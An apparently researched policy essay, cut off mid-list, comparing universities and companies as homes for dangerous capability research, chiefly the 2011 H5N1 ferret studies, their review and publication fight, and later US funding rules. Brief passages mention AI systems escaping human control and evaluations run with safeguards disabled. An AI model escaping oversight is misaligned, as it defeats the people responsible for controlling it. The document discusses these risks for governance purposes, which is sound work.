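# Is academia a safer home for dangerous capability research than industry?

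## What is dangerous capability research, and why might a university be safer for it?

Dangerous capability research creates, enhances or measures an ability that could cause large-scale harm if it escaped or someone stole or misused it. In the best-known example, university laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus around 2011 so that it could spread between mammals. An example in artificial intelligence (AI) is testing whether a model can break into a company's computer network without human help. Such work is a small part of both virology and AI research. In Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*, the virologist Michael Imperiale, who advised US officials on whether the H5N1 papers should be published, estimated that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do the riskiest kind of pathogen research.

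Gain of function is the broadest term in the dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) applies it to any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. Such mutations happen constantly in nature, and many of the experiments that induce them are low-risk. The dispute is about the small share of this research that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the term "dangerous gain-of-function research" and defines it by outcome. The term covers work that has a substantial risk of, for example, making an agent more transmissible or a vaccine less effective, if serious harm to society could follow.

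Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but someone could also use its results to do harm. Biosafety means protecting people and the environment from accidental exposure or release, such as a technician catching a virus at work. Biosecurity means protecting pathogens and hazardous knowledge from theft and deliberate misuse, such as a technician selling a vial of the virus.

Laboratories use four levels of physical containment, called biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. Level 3 is for agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, and it requires controlled entry and inward airflow. Level 4, for lethal agents that usually have no vaccine or treatment, adds sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply. A high level makes an escape less likely, but it has no bearing on whether anyone should do the experiment.

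A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Its developer mainly has to protect the weights, the learned numbers that make it up, because anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm. Testers who want to know the worst a model can do often switch off its safeguards, so during the test they are running a more dangerous system than the public can use.

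### The case for universities

A university has no product to sell, so its researchers can drop a risky project without losing a market and report bad news without hurting a share price. Results appear in journals, so peers elsewhere criticise the work and try to repeat it, and outsiders can see what a laboratory did and object. Much of the money is public and comes with conditions, so a government can demand a safety review before it pays and can cut off an institution that skips one. Institutions that take money from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for certain biological research must run an institutional biosafety committee, a local panel that reviews such work.

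Virologists have defended this system, though mostly against calls for tighter review rather than against companies. In 2014 Vincent Racaniello of Columbia University planned a website called Scientists for Science. Hundreds of people signed its statement of confidence in existing biosafety standards, Undark reported.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, wants a network of independent non-profit laboratories to build defences against AI systems that escape human control. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) argued that investors' expectations of rising revenue could lead a company to sacrifice some safety. For instance, an AI that cannot act on its own is safer but has far fewer commercial uses. Bengio was also wary of government funding, because governments might want the technology for military or political dominance,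 so he proposed that several democracies fund the laboratories and set the terms together.

Bengio would also give up openness, which makes his proposal harder to use as an argument for universities. Bengio (2023), in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, told a US advisory committee that the laboratories would run much like academic ones, except that the research would be classified and shared only within the network. Such a laboratory would still be free from shareholders, but it would lose most outside scrutiny.

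Bengio has since founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that is developing an AI system to monitor other AI systems. LawZero says it is a non-profit to insulate itself from "market and government pressures". In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to it (LawZero, 2026). Taking that much money from two governments is in tension with the aim of insulation from government pressure, although having two government funders is closer to Bengio's original design than having one.

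Larger plans go by the name "CERN for AI", after the particle-physics laboratory that European governments set up in 1954. Chatham House describes the idea as an international coalition for AI research on CERN's scale and in its collaborative spirit. Beyond that the plans differ a good deal:

- The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) covers a version that would put the training of frontier models into one international facility.
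- Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, whose case appears in CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), want a single European centre with long-term public commitment and CERN's independence. Cairne, a European confederation of AI laboratories, counts purely public funding among the reasons for CERN's success, because it protects decisions from private interests, according to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*.
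- The Centre for Future Generations' *EU needs a CERN moment* sets out a public-private institute instead, and puts the cost of a world-class AI developer at €30–35 billion over three years.

Some support comes from inside industry. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he had long hoped that developers would collaborate "in a scientific way" as human-level AI drew near (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). But the European plans heavily emphasise competitiveness and technological sovereignty, and a laboratory built to catch up with American companies would be under some of the same pressure to hurry. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage favours pooling AI development but calls the lack of a detailed plan the biggest obstacle.

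### The case for companies

A company can order its researchers to follow a safety rule, but a university often cannot or does not. The National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014), a study of academic chemistry, likens the head of a university laboratory to a small business owner, who is responsible for everything and answers to no boss about safety. Provosts and deans are like mayors, who rely on inspections and the occasional closure. Industrial and government laboratories have a management hierarchy with authority and accountability. University laboratories also depend on students and junior researchers who leave after a few years and may avoid raising a hazard because they need their supervisor's good opinion.

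*Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia* (Prpich and Unnerstall, 2022) cites a comparison in which 43% of industrial researchers used risk assessment methods before an experiment, against 18% of academic researchers. Neither the paper nor the comparison concerns pathogens or AI, or recommends moving research into companies. The gap may be narrower in high-containment laboratories, which follow much stricter rules than ordinary chemistry labs, although virology professors work within the same flat organizational structure as chemistry professors.

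Academics build careers on publishing papers, but a company can use a result without publishing it. Trade secrecy gives the company a selfish reason to keep a dangerous result to itself and, when the secret is as valuable as a frontier model's weights, to spend heavily on guarding it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* lists security among the four most critical features of a public AI laboratory. Such a laboratory would have to find money for protection that companies already have a commercial motive to buy. The drawback of company secrecy is that it can also hide accidents and failed safety tests.

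Another consideration is liability, the prospect of paying for the harm one causes. Gerald Epstein, a biosecurity expert who helped write the US government's review rules for risky pathogen research, said in Undark's *Overseeing the Research That Might Start a Pandemic* (2024) that an institution whose research harms outsiders may have to compensate them. He added that it could hardly claim a pandemic caused by a pandemic agent was unforeseeable. This applies to universities as much as to firms. Pielke, in *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research*, expects liability insurance to make universities supervise risky work more strictly. Liability is therefore a reason to prefer companies only if courts and insurers press them harder than they press universities. Its effect on firms is also limited, because the damages from a pandemic would exceed the assets of almost any firm, and a firm cannot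 lose more than it has.

### Five claims to test

"Universities are safer" bundles together several claims that could be true or false separately.

| Part | What should hold if universities are safer | What should hold if companies are safer |
|---|---|---|
| Review before the work starts | Independent reviewers see risky projects early and can stop them | Managers stop risky projects more reliably than committees of colleagues do |
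| Incentives | The pursuit of papers and grants leads to less risk-taking than the pursuit of profit | Fear of lawsuits and lost business restrains firms more than academic careers restrain professors |
| Publication | Open results let others catch errors, and help few people do harm | Firms withhold hazardous results, and science loses little |
| Accidents | University laboratories have fewer accidents when they do the same work | Company laboratories do |
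| Theft | Universities keep pathogens, data and model weights out of the wrong hands | Company security does this better |

Improving one part of safety can worsen another. Openness helps peers find mistakes, but it also helps thieves and terrorists. The importance of each part also varies by field. One infected worker can start an outbreak of a virus that spreads between people, while a stolen AI model can cause harm for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

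All five parts concern the risk of a given project, but the total risk also depends on how many projects there are. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, and a co-author argued in 2014 that each study with a potential pandemic pathogen carries a small but real chance of starting a chain of infection. Prominent virologists replied that the two had misread the infection data and overstated the danger. Whatever the right figure is, if each project has an independent probability p of causing a disaster, then n projects have a probability of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of causing at least one. To use invented numbers, fifty projects at 1 in 1,000 each give a sector a total risk of 4.9%, while five projects at 3 in 1,000 each give 1.5%, so the sector with safer laboratories would be more dangerous overall.

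Proposals for public AI laboratories differ on how many to build. A single international facility would leave fewer places to guard. Bengio wants several laboratories so that if one fails or falls into the wrong hands, the others can respond. More sites mean more chances of an accident but also, if Bengio is right, a better chance of surviving one.

Projects differ enormously in how much harm they could do, so it also matters how they are chosen. Racaniello defended the academic way of choosing, arguing that "you cannot tell scientists what to work on" because nobody knows where the next good result will come from. Companies choose by expected revenue. This may keep them away from the most dangerous virology, since there is little obvious money in a more transmissible flu virus, and Epstein is not sure that any private firm does such work. But it may also draw them towards the most dangerous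 AI, because there is a great deal of money in more capable and more autonomous systems.

### Payer, employer and site

"Academia" and "industry" are loose labels, because a project's funder, the researchers' employer and the laboratory may belong to different sectors. In 2018 Canadian academics announced that they had synthesised horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, as a possible vaccine. The pharmaceutical industry funded their work, according to the National Defense University's *Private sector research could pose a pandemic risk*, so critics of universities and critics of companies could both cite the case. The NIH, a US government agency, paid for coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China through EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit. LawZero grew out of Mila, an AI institute in Québec, has funding from two governments, and will get its computing power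 through a partnership with two private data-centre companies, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026).

The distinction matters because the payer, the employer and the site each control different safeguards. The payer can attach conditions to the money. The employer controls careers, discipline and the freedom to publish. The site determines the locks, the air handling, the local safety staff and which country's law applies. In its 2026 policy, the U.S. government counts universities, companies and government agencies as research institutions. The policy binds only institutions that receive federal life-sciences money, though the government strongly encourages others to follow equivalent procedures.

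Government laboratories, a third possible home for this research, have public money and no product to sell, like universities, and a chain of command, like companies. In theory they combine many of the advantages of both, but the US laboratory lapses that alarmed Lipsitch and others in 2014 happened at the NIH and at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency.

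A fair comparison of academia and industry would require both to run the same experiment, such as the same modification of the same pathogen at the same containment level, or the same evaluation of the same AI model. Such matched cases are almost never available. In the United States, the NIH has historically funded the riskiest pathogen work, while companies train most frontier AI models, so a raw comparison of the sectors largely compares pathogen research with AI development. Even within chemistry, Prpich and Unnerstall note, academic experiments are smaller and more intermittent than industrial ones and involve fewer people. These differences alone lead to fewer serious accidents, however careless the laboratory.

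Missing records make it harder to compare the sectors' safety. When Undark's *Warning* (2016) appeared, no government agency or university association systematically tracked safety violations at academic laboratories, and companies can treat their own incidents as confidential. The sector that reports more will look more dangerous. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety when the feared event is rare. If a sector had completed 100 project-years without a disaster, the usual statistical bound would still allow a risk of up to about 3% per project-year, which is enormous for a possible pandemic.

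## What happened when university laboratories made H5N1 spread between mammals?

H5N1 bird flu began infecting people in 1997. Over the next fifteen years it rarely, if ever, passed from one person to another, and nearly everyone who caught it had been close to infected poultry. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases, 364 of them fatal, according to the Congressional Research Service's March 2013 report *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Virologists did not know whether the virus could evolve to spread easily between people. The answer mattered to governments deciding whether to spend their flu money on H5N1 or something else, because a virus that spread easily and stayed as deadly might cause a catastrophic pandemic.

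In 2011, two university groups, Ron Fouchier's at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, each made an altered virus that spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets are the animals that flu researchers most often use as stand-ins for people.

### Who asked for the experiments, and who checked them

In 2006 the NIH convened a panel of experts to set priorities for bird flu research. The panel called for experiments on how the virus might come to spread from person to person, and the NIH then commissioned several, including Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Robert Webster, a virologist on the panel, recalled that members paid close attention to biosafety but that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface" (*Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, reprinted from Nature by Scientific American, May 2012).

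Murdock and Koepsell (2014) note in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* that Erasmus, in Rotterdam, had been considering such research since 1997. The idea therefore did not come from the NIH. They also point to Fouchier's patents and other industry affiliations, from which they presume some interest in commercial uses. So even this standard example of academic research had a government customer and links to companies.

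By 2006 the US government already had a list of experiments that deserved close scrutiny. After someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress asked the National Academies for advice. A committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink named seven types, such as making a vaccine ineffective. On the committee's recommendation, the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises on dual-use research and first met in 2005. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair during the H5N1 affair, said that the ferret experiments matched at least two of the seven types.

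In 2007 the NSABB proposed that researchers and their institutions screen projects for dual-use risks from the start. Scientific American reported that scientists resisted what they saw as cumbersome new rules, and the government still had no comprehensive system when the H5N1 papers were ready.

The Rotterdam project did go through a good deal of review. The Dutch health minister, Edith Schippers, listed the checks in a letter of 17 February 2012, which is in the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), the file of the lower house of parliament on bird flu:

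- The virology department discussed the plan internally and then with the medical centre's biosafety officer and facility managers.
- The NIH and its parent, the US Department of Health and Human Services, assessed the proposal with the help of outside experts.
- The Dutch environment ministry consulted a national commission on genetic modification and then issued a permit with strict safety conditions.
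- The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention inspected the laboratory, most recently in February 2011. Its inspectors looked at biosecurity, training and emergency procedures as well as biosafety.

These reviewers mainly asked whether the laboratory could do the work safely. Schippers wrote that the Dutch permit decision did not depend on whether the research or its publication was desirable. In a debate on 8 March, also in the Tweede Kamer file, the Christian Democrat MP Ormel complained that nobody had asked the key question, whether to do such research at all. That September, two ministers and a state secretary told the Tweede Kamer that the Netherlands had no policy for dual-use research at any stage, from the application to the published paper.

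Fouchier had sat on the advisory board for a Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity in 2007, and he consulted the code when he began the H5N1 project. Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had worked on the code, said so in an interview in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). Fouchier was convinced that the experiments were compatible with the code. Van der Bruggen thought it unfair to call this hypocrisy, because a code of conduct makes scientists think about a problem but does not tell them whether a particular experiment is acceptable. The case still counts against self-review, because a well-informed scientist, acting in good faith under a code he had helped with, saw no reason to stop, and no outsider was responsible for challenging his judgment.

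### The advice to redact, and the pause

Fouchier announced the result at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011. *Dangerous for ferrets* (Doherty and Thomas, 2012) says it was the talk of the meeting. Doherty and Thomas learned only later that Kawaoka had similar findings and that other groups had apparently tried and failed. Fouchier's description of the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make" helped make the result a news story.

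Fouchier had sent a paper to the American journal Science, and Kawaoka had sent one to the British journal Nature. The Congressional Research Service found that the NIH did not know its money had produced dual-use results until the researchers submitted these papers. On 12 October couriers delivered the manuscripts to eight members of the NSABB, with instructions to destroy them after the review. The rest of the board soon joined the review, and the members spent five and a half weeks on it.

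On 21 November the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions but to share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. It had never recommended such a restriction before. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, was at first uncomfortable with redaction but came to feel that it would be wrong "to put a recipe out there".

The advice was not binding. The health department endorsed it in December but had no authority over journals, at home or abroad. The authors accepted the redactions under protest, and the editors wanted the government to find a way to get the missing details to scientists who needed them.

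On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and several dozen other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind. They wanted time to explain the work to the public and for governments to think about policy. US agencies that ran or funded such research said they would respect the pause. The researchers later extended it, and it lasted until January 2013.

The pause is the best evidence of academic self-restraint in this episode. No law required it, and scientists in a competitive field gave up a year of experiments. But it applied only to new experiments, and both groups already had their results, so it did not affect the two papers in dispute. In the later months, conscience was not the only reason to wait, since NIH-funded scientists also needed the agency to change its funding rules, as Murdock and Koepsell note. The US government's funding pause, which covered more viruses,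 came in 2014.

### Why nobody could share the details selectively

The NSABB had proposed sharing the methods only with scientists who had a legitimate need for them, but US policy had no category between open and classified research. A 1985 presidential directive holds that the results of fundamental research should be open to everyone unless the government classifies them. Tu argued in *Between Publishing and Perishing* that the board had departed from this policy and that its proposal might give a false sense of security. Hundreds of scientists would have qualified to see the details. The FBI identified Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher in a US government laboratory, as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, and someone in his position could have claimed a legitimate need.

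Export control was a more immediate obstacle. Governments restrict the export of technical information about dangerous pathogens as well as the pathogens themselves. The United States exempts fundamental research if scientists would ordinarily publish it and nobody has to clear it for security reasons first. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that research loses this exemption once the government makes a security review a condition of funding, and that a foreign scientist working in the same American laboratory may then need a licence to see the results. The Dutch government had to issue a special licence, with strict conditions, before health experts could discuss the details of Fouchier's work at a small meeting in Geneva, according to a letter of 7 March 2012 in the Tweede Kamer file.

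Freedom-of-information laws were another problem because they let citizens demand documents from public bodies, including any health ministry that received the confidential details. Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, told the NSABB that such laws in other countries, together with export rules, made it impossible to quickly set up a system for selective release.

Redaction also threatened the supply of viruses. Flu researchers depend on samples from the countries where outbreaks occur, and for years those countries had complained about how little they got in return. In 2011 the WHO's members agreed to a framework that links access to samples with a share in the benefits of the research. Officials in Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, saw an American decision to redact as withholding the research. If such countries stopped sending samples, the world would be worse at detecting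 the kind of pandemic that the research was about.

It was also late to impose secrecy, because scientists outside the two laboratories already knew a good deal about the methods and results. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University professor who wanted this kind of research to stop, called controls on publication "utterly futile". A company might find secrecy easier, because its staff do not usually present unfinished work at conferences. At a university, anyone who wants to keep a result confidential has to make that decision before the first talk, and probably before the first experiment.

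### Geneva and the second vote

The WHO held its meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. The participants concluded that a redacted paper would add nothing of value and that full publication was better for public health. They set two conditions: a plan for explaining the studies to the public and a review of safety and security.

Most of the participants at the meeting were flu researchers. The Dutch government complained to the Tweede Kamer that no expert in security or non-proliferation had attended, and asked for a separate assessment of the security and proliferation risks. Gerbrands, an MP for the Party for Freedom, had little confidence in a panel with so many virologists, including the Rotterdam researchers. The participants were well qualified to judge how the studies could help public health, but much less qualified to judge whether someone might misuse them.

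The NIH then asked the NSABB to reconsider. On 29 and 30 March the board met at the NIH's headquarters in front of about 60 administrators and officials. Members read the revised manuscripts in silence for two hours, questioned the authors and heard a classified security briefing. Some members learned for the first time that the altered viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets. Collins's legal points had in effect ruled out redaction, so the choice was between publishing in full and not publishing.

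The 18 members present voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought that the revised papers would not help anyone do harm in the near term and might improve flu surveillance, while the minority thought that Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse. Keim said afterwards that even those who voted for publication were uneasy about how dangerous the virus really was.

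The health secretary and Collins accepted the advice in April. Collins (2012) explained in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that the decision took account of US law and international obligations as well as the risks and benefits. Nature published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and Science published Fouchier's in June. The journals' editors drew opposite lessons. Nature's said they would not consider redacting key details from any future paper, while Science's supported an international system for giving sensitive results to people with a need to know.

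### An advisory board inside the funding agency

The NIH had paid for both studies. It also managed the NSABB, and many of the board's members depended on NIH grants for their own research. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute for infectious diseases, sat on the board without a vote. In December 2011, shortly after the health department endorsed the advice to redact, Fauci, Collins and a colleague defended the research in a Washington Post article headlined "A Flu Virus Risk Worth Taking".

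Michael Imperiale, who had served on the board since it began, said that the risk of offending the agency by voting against publication had crossed his mind, but that he had followed his conscience. Fauci called the idea of revenge against board members "preposterous". Michael Osterholm, a public-health researcher on the board, complained in a letter that the speakers at the March meeting were one-sided and favoured publication. The NIH official who directed the board disagreed, but David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, also found the process unbalanced and said there was too little time to assess new data.

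The votes suggest that the NIH did not simply control the board. The same board, with the same ties, had embarrassed the NIH in November by advising against full publication of research that the agency had commissioned, and a third of the voters held out in March. The board also had good reasons to change course, including the new information and the collapse of the redaction plan. Still, the people who had a stake in the research chose the speakers and set the timetable, which raised a suspicion that a board in another agency would have avoided. An in-house review panel at a company would have much the same problem, since its members would depend on the company for their salaries.

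On 29 March, while the board was meeting, the US government released a policy that required agencies to look for dual-use risks in the projects they funded. Keim objected that it did not require disinterested reviewers. The NIH reviewed 785 projects on the pathogens covered and judged ten to be dual-use research of concern, seven of them involving flu. All ten were at outside institutions, although 404 of the 785 were the NIH's own. That may fairly reflect the research, but the NIH was judging its own projects. The review at least suggests that searching for such projects was feasible and that the NIH could have tried it years earlier.

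### The Dutch export licence

The American debate surprised the Dutch government. Officials saw an export licence as the only instrument they had, according to slides from a 2015 meeting in Geneva posted by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office. European rules require a licence to send certain pathogens, or detailed information about them, out of the European Union. The rules exempt basic scientific research, but the government did not accept that the exemption covered Fouchier's manuscript.

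In April 2012 officials warned Fouchier that publishing without a licence could mean up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. He at first planned to ignore the requirement, then applied under protest. On 27 April the state secretary responsible for exports told the lower house of the Dutch parliament that he had decided to grant the licence, partly because of the NSABB's new advice.

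Erasmus went to court anyway, because it wanted a ruling that scientists do not need export licences for papers. It lost in September 2013, when a district court in Haarlem upheld the government's position. The ruling meant that similar studies in future would need a permit too, as CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported. In mid-2015 the Amsterdam appeal court annulled that judgment without deciding the question. Erasmus had asked for a licence and received one, the judges reasoned, so it had nothing to complain about and the lower court should never have taken the case. (The UNODA slides date the decision to 22 June, Arms Control Law to 15 July.)

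The courts therefore never settled whether the paper was basic research. Van der Bruggen said that the common opinion in 2015 was that scientists still had to apply for a licence, and that anyone who objected should sue before applying. He also noticed that Fouchier was inconsistent, calling the work fundamental in the licence dispute but saying on other occasions that it was meant to help prevent bird flu or find vaccines. Many defenders of dual-use research have this difficulty, because the more practical benefit they claim for an experiment, the less it looks like basic science.

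The American version of the exemption favours universities over companies because it depends on whether researchers normally publish such work. A firm that did the same experiment and kept the results as a trade secret could not call it fundamental research, and would need a licence to send the data to a laboratory abroad. A professor could send the same data without one if nobody had imposed a security review.

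The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed a permanent commission that researchers could consult throughout a project. The government rejected the idea in October 2014 because it thought its export-control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen replied that those offices were not independent, and that dual-use research raises issues beyond export control.

### Was the knowledge worth the risk?

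Fouchier began his case for the research by noting that it had proved well-respected virologists wrong. Until a few years earlier, they had believed that H5N1 could never become airborne between mammals. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* records his argument that scientists in affected countries could now look for the same warning signs in wild viruses. If they found them, governments could stamp out the outbreak aggressively, with antiviral drugs and vaccines as a last resort. He accepted that bioterrorism was a danger in general but thought terrorists had much easier options than this virus.

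A majority of the NSABB accepted much of this argument. They thought the results might improve surveillance and help officials decide which vaccines to develop and stockpile. They also feared that secrecy would damage the international cooperation that pandemic preparation depends on.

The minority doubted that the benefits would arrive soon. Viruses in nature may not evolve as they do in a laboratory, so field teams that focused on laboratory findings could miss something more important. Surveillance was also too weak to detect a highly transmissible virus before it had spread. This is a serious objection to the practical case, because a warning sign is of little use if nobody can see it in time. It does not weaken the scientific case, since knowing that H5N1 could spread between mammals at all was a reason to take the virus more seriously.

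Other critics worried more about an accident than about terrorists. The NSABB found that both groups had worked under rigorous biosafety conditions, and the accidents at Wisconsin date from 2013, after the papers were published. But governments disagreed about what was safe enough. Canada raised the required containment level for such research from 3 to 4. Fouchier said the Dutch government reviewed its rules and kept an enhanced version of level 3 (CIDRAP News, *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*, 2012). There are far fewer level 4 laboratories and they cost more to run, so a rule like Canada's means less of the research gets done.

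Most experts accepted that the research could help against a pandemic and that it could start one. They disagreed about how likely each was, and the Congressional Research Service noted that there was no generally accepted way to estimate the probabilities. The argument has continued as H5N1 has spread among cattle. A 2025 review, *Pandemic risk stemming from the bovine H5N1 outbreak*, argues that scientists must study viruses that could easily evolve from those now in circulation, and that cautious regulators and public hostility to virology are hindering that work. This is a reasonable argument for continuing the research, but it does not show that the 2012 papers have brought practical benefits. Showing that would take an example of an outbreak that health officials caught or contained because of them.

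### No company to compare it with

The public record contains no comparable company case, so the H5N1 episode alone cannot show whether universities or companies are safer. Gerald Epstein doubts that any private firm does such work, which suggests there may be no case to find. But the record would look the same if a firm had done the experiment and not disclosed it.

Several of the failures had little to do with the research being done at universities. A company with the same NIH contract would probably have faced the same reviewers asking the same questions about containment. The Dutch permit was issued under law on genetically modified organisms, which also applies to companies. The lack of a dual-use policy was a failure by governments.

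The drive to publish was more distinctively academic. Murdock and Koepsell argue that scientists gain from visibility and prestigious papers, while Fouchier did not bear the risk that his announcement created. But the announcement also alerted the security officials. It allowed members of the Dutch parliament to question ministers about a virus in Rotterdam before the paper came out, and scientists elsewhere to dispute the benefits in print.

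The affair also showed that a funder can restrict only researchers who want its money. The NIH could attach new conditions to its grants, but Fouchier said he "would not be silenced by the Americans anymore" and carried on with funding from the European Union.

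## Did the US funding pause and later rules reach both universities and companies?

Since 2014 the US government has tried several times to control experiments like the H5N1 studies, mostly by refusing to pay for them. It paused funding for some of this work in October 2014, set up a review system in 2017, wrote a broader one in 2024, and banned federal funding for the most dangerous experiments in July 2026. Each of these measures is a funding condition, so it applies to universities and companies alike, but only if they take federal money. In practice the rules have mostly governed academics, because American research universities depend heavily on federal grants, while companies can often pay for their own research.

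### The pause of October 2014

Accidents in the government's own laboratories set off the pause. Shea (2014), in *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, lists what federal officials had found that year: undeclared pathogens in insecure laboratories, workers who might have been exposed without protection, and staff who had not followed approved procedures. Some of the lapses were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which oversees security at other laboratories. Its director said the lapses might mean that scientists who regularly handled such pathogens had become careless. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) cites these accidents as the reason for reassessing the risks and benefits of gain-of-function work. Presumably officials thought that if the government's own specialists made such mistakes, university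 virologists might too.

The pause covered influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The last two are coronaviruses that cause severe respiratory disease. The government would not release new money for projects that could reasonably be expected to make one of these viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between mammals through the air. In answers published that November, the U.S. Government (2014) said it had chosen these viruses because they can cause pandemics. The pause applied to any flu virus, including mild ones. It did not apply to computer modelling, or to tests of natural viruses unless the tests were likely to make them more dangerous, and it was not meant to disrupt flu surveillance.

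The NIH's infectious-disease institute wrote to at least 14 institutions, which together held 18 grants or contracts. Shea's count does not separate universities from companies. These awards were a tiny part of the institute's work, as it issued 1,008 grants in the 2013 financial year alone. The letters asked the lead scientists to judge whether the pause applied to their projects, and the NIH then discussed the details with them.

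For projects already under way, the effect of the pause depended largely on whether the government funded them through a contract or a grant. A federal contract buys work that the government has specified, while a grant supports a project that the researcher proposed. The government stopped the contract work but only asked grant holders to pause voluntarily. Two laboratories doing the same experiment could therefore have had different obligations, regardless of whether they belonged to universities or companies. The NIH still had some leverage over grant holders because it refused to pay continuation funding for the affected research, so a professor who carried on would have run out of federal money at the next instalment.

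In its announcement of 17 October, the U.S. Government (2014) said it would "encourage" researchers without government funding to join a voluntary pause. They did not have to reply or report anything, so there is no public record of whether any were doing the research covered by the pause, or how many stopped.

The head of a funding agency could exempt a project by finding in writing that it was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Francis Collins, the NIH director, told the New York Times that the pause affected 21 projects already under way and that 10 of them, on flu or MERS, later received exceptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. So many exceptions could mean that the pause's definition had caught a lot of work that public health needed, or that the NIH was lenient towards research it had chosen to fund.

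The announcement surprised many researchers and left them unsure how to proceed, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. Marc Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who had warned about the risk of starting a pandemic, called it "really excellent news". Shea pointed out that the government rarely used funding moratoria. Since 2001 it had addressed concerns about the misuse of biology through guidance and left institutions to assess their own projects case by case. Shea also said a moratorium could delay results, drive scientists out of the field, and push research to countries with fewer restrictions.

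Officials planned to finish the process in less than a year, but it took more than three. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on 19 December 2017.

### The EcoHealth grant

In 2016 the NIH had to decide whether the pause covered the coronavirus research it was funding in Wuhan through EcoHealth Alliance. The researchers proposed to make more altered viruses, some from bat coronaviruses related to SARS and some from MERS.

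NIH managers noticed the problem. They referred the proposal to an internal committee that decided which studies fell under the pause, and the committee let the work go ahead, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group that criticizes this research, so its account is not neutral. The pause applied only if the altered viruses could reasonably be expected to be more dangerous in mammals, and the committee did not expect them to be.

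The NIH did require EcoHealth to stop and tell the agency if any altered virus grew much better than the original. In October 2021 the NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly. EcoHealth disputed this and said it had disclosed the data years earlier. In January 2025 the health department barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

The case is notorious because of the argument over whether the COVID-19 pandemic began in a laboratory, although the bat viruses in the Wuhan studies were only distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 (Science, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). Enforcement went badly. NIH staff asked the right question before the experiments started, but the people who answered it worked for the agency funding the grant. The NIH then depended on a grantee in New York to report what happened in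 a laboratory in Wuhan. The serious penalty came more than eight years after the decision.

The funding condition still gave American officials some view of the work. If a private company had paid the Wuhan laboratory for the same experiments, no US reviewer would have had to see the proposal, and the NIH could not have asked for the results.

### Four reviews under the 2017 framework

The framework that replaced the pause could apply to any pathogen instead of just three, but it covered only work that could reasonably be expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Such a pathogen had to be likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death in many of them. It counted as enhanced if someone had increased its ability to spread or to cause disease.

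The scientists who scored grant applications for the NIH could note that a project might qualify for the review, but the note did not affect the score. NIH staff then checked the projects the agency was considering funding and referred any that qualified to a health department panel with members from several fields. The panel weighed the projects' risks and benefits before the agency decided whether to fund them.

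Only four projects ever got that far. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a page kept by the health department's preparedness office, gives their histories:

- Two were bird flu projects that had passed scientific review in 2013. The pause caught them, and the researchers spent the money on other work. The panel approved both with changes after a referral in 2018, and the NIH released the funds in 2019.
- One, referred in 2019, was part of a network of flu research centres. The panel refused the part that involved enhanced pathogens, and the NIH funded the rest.
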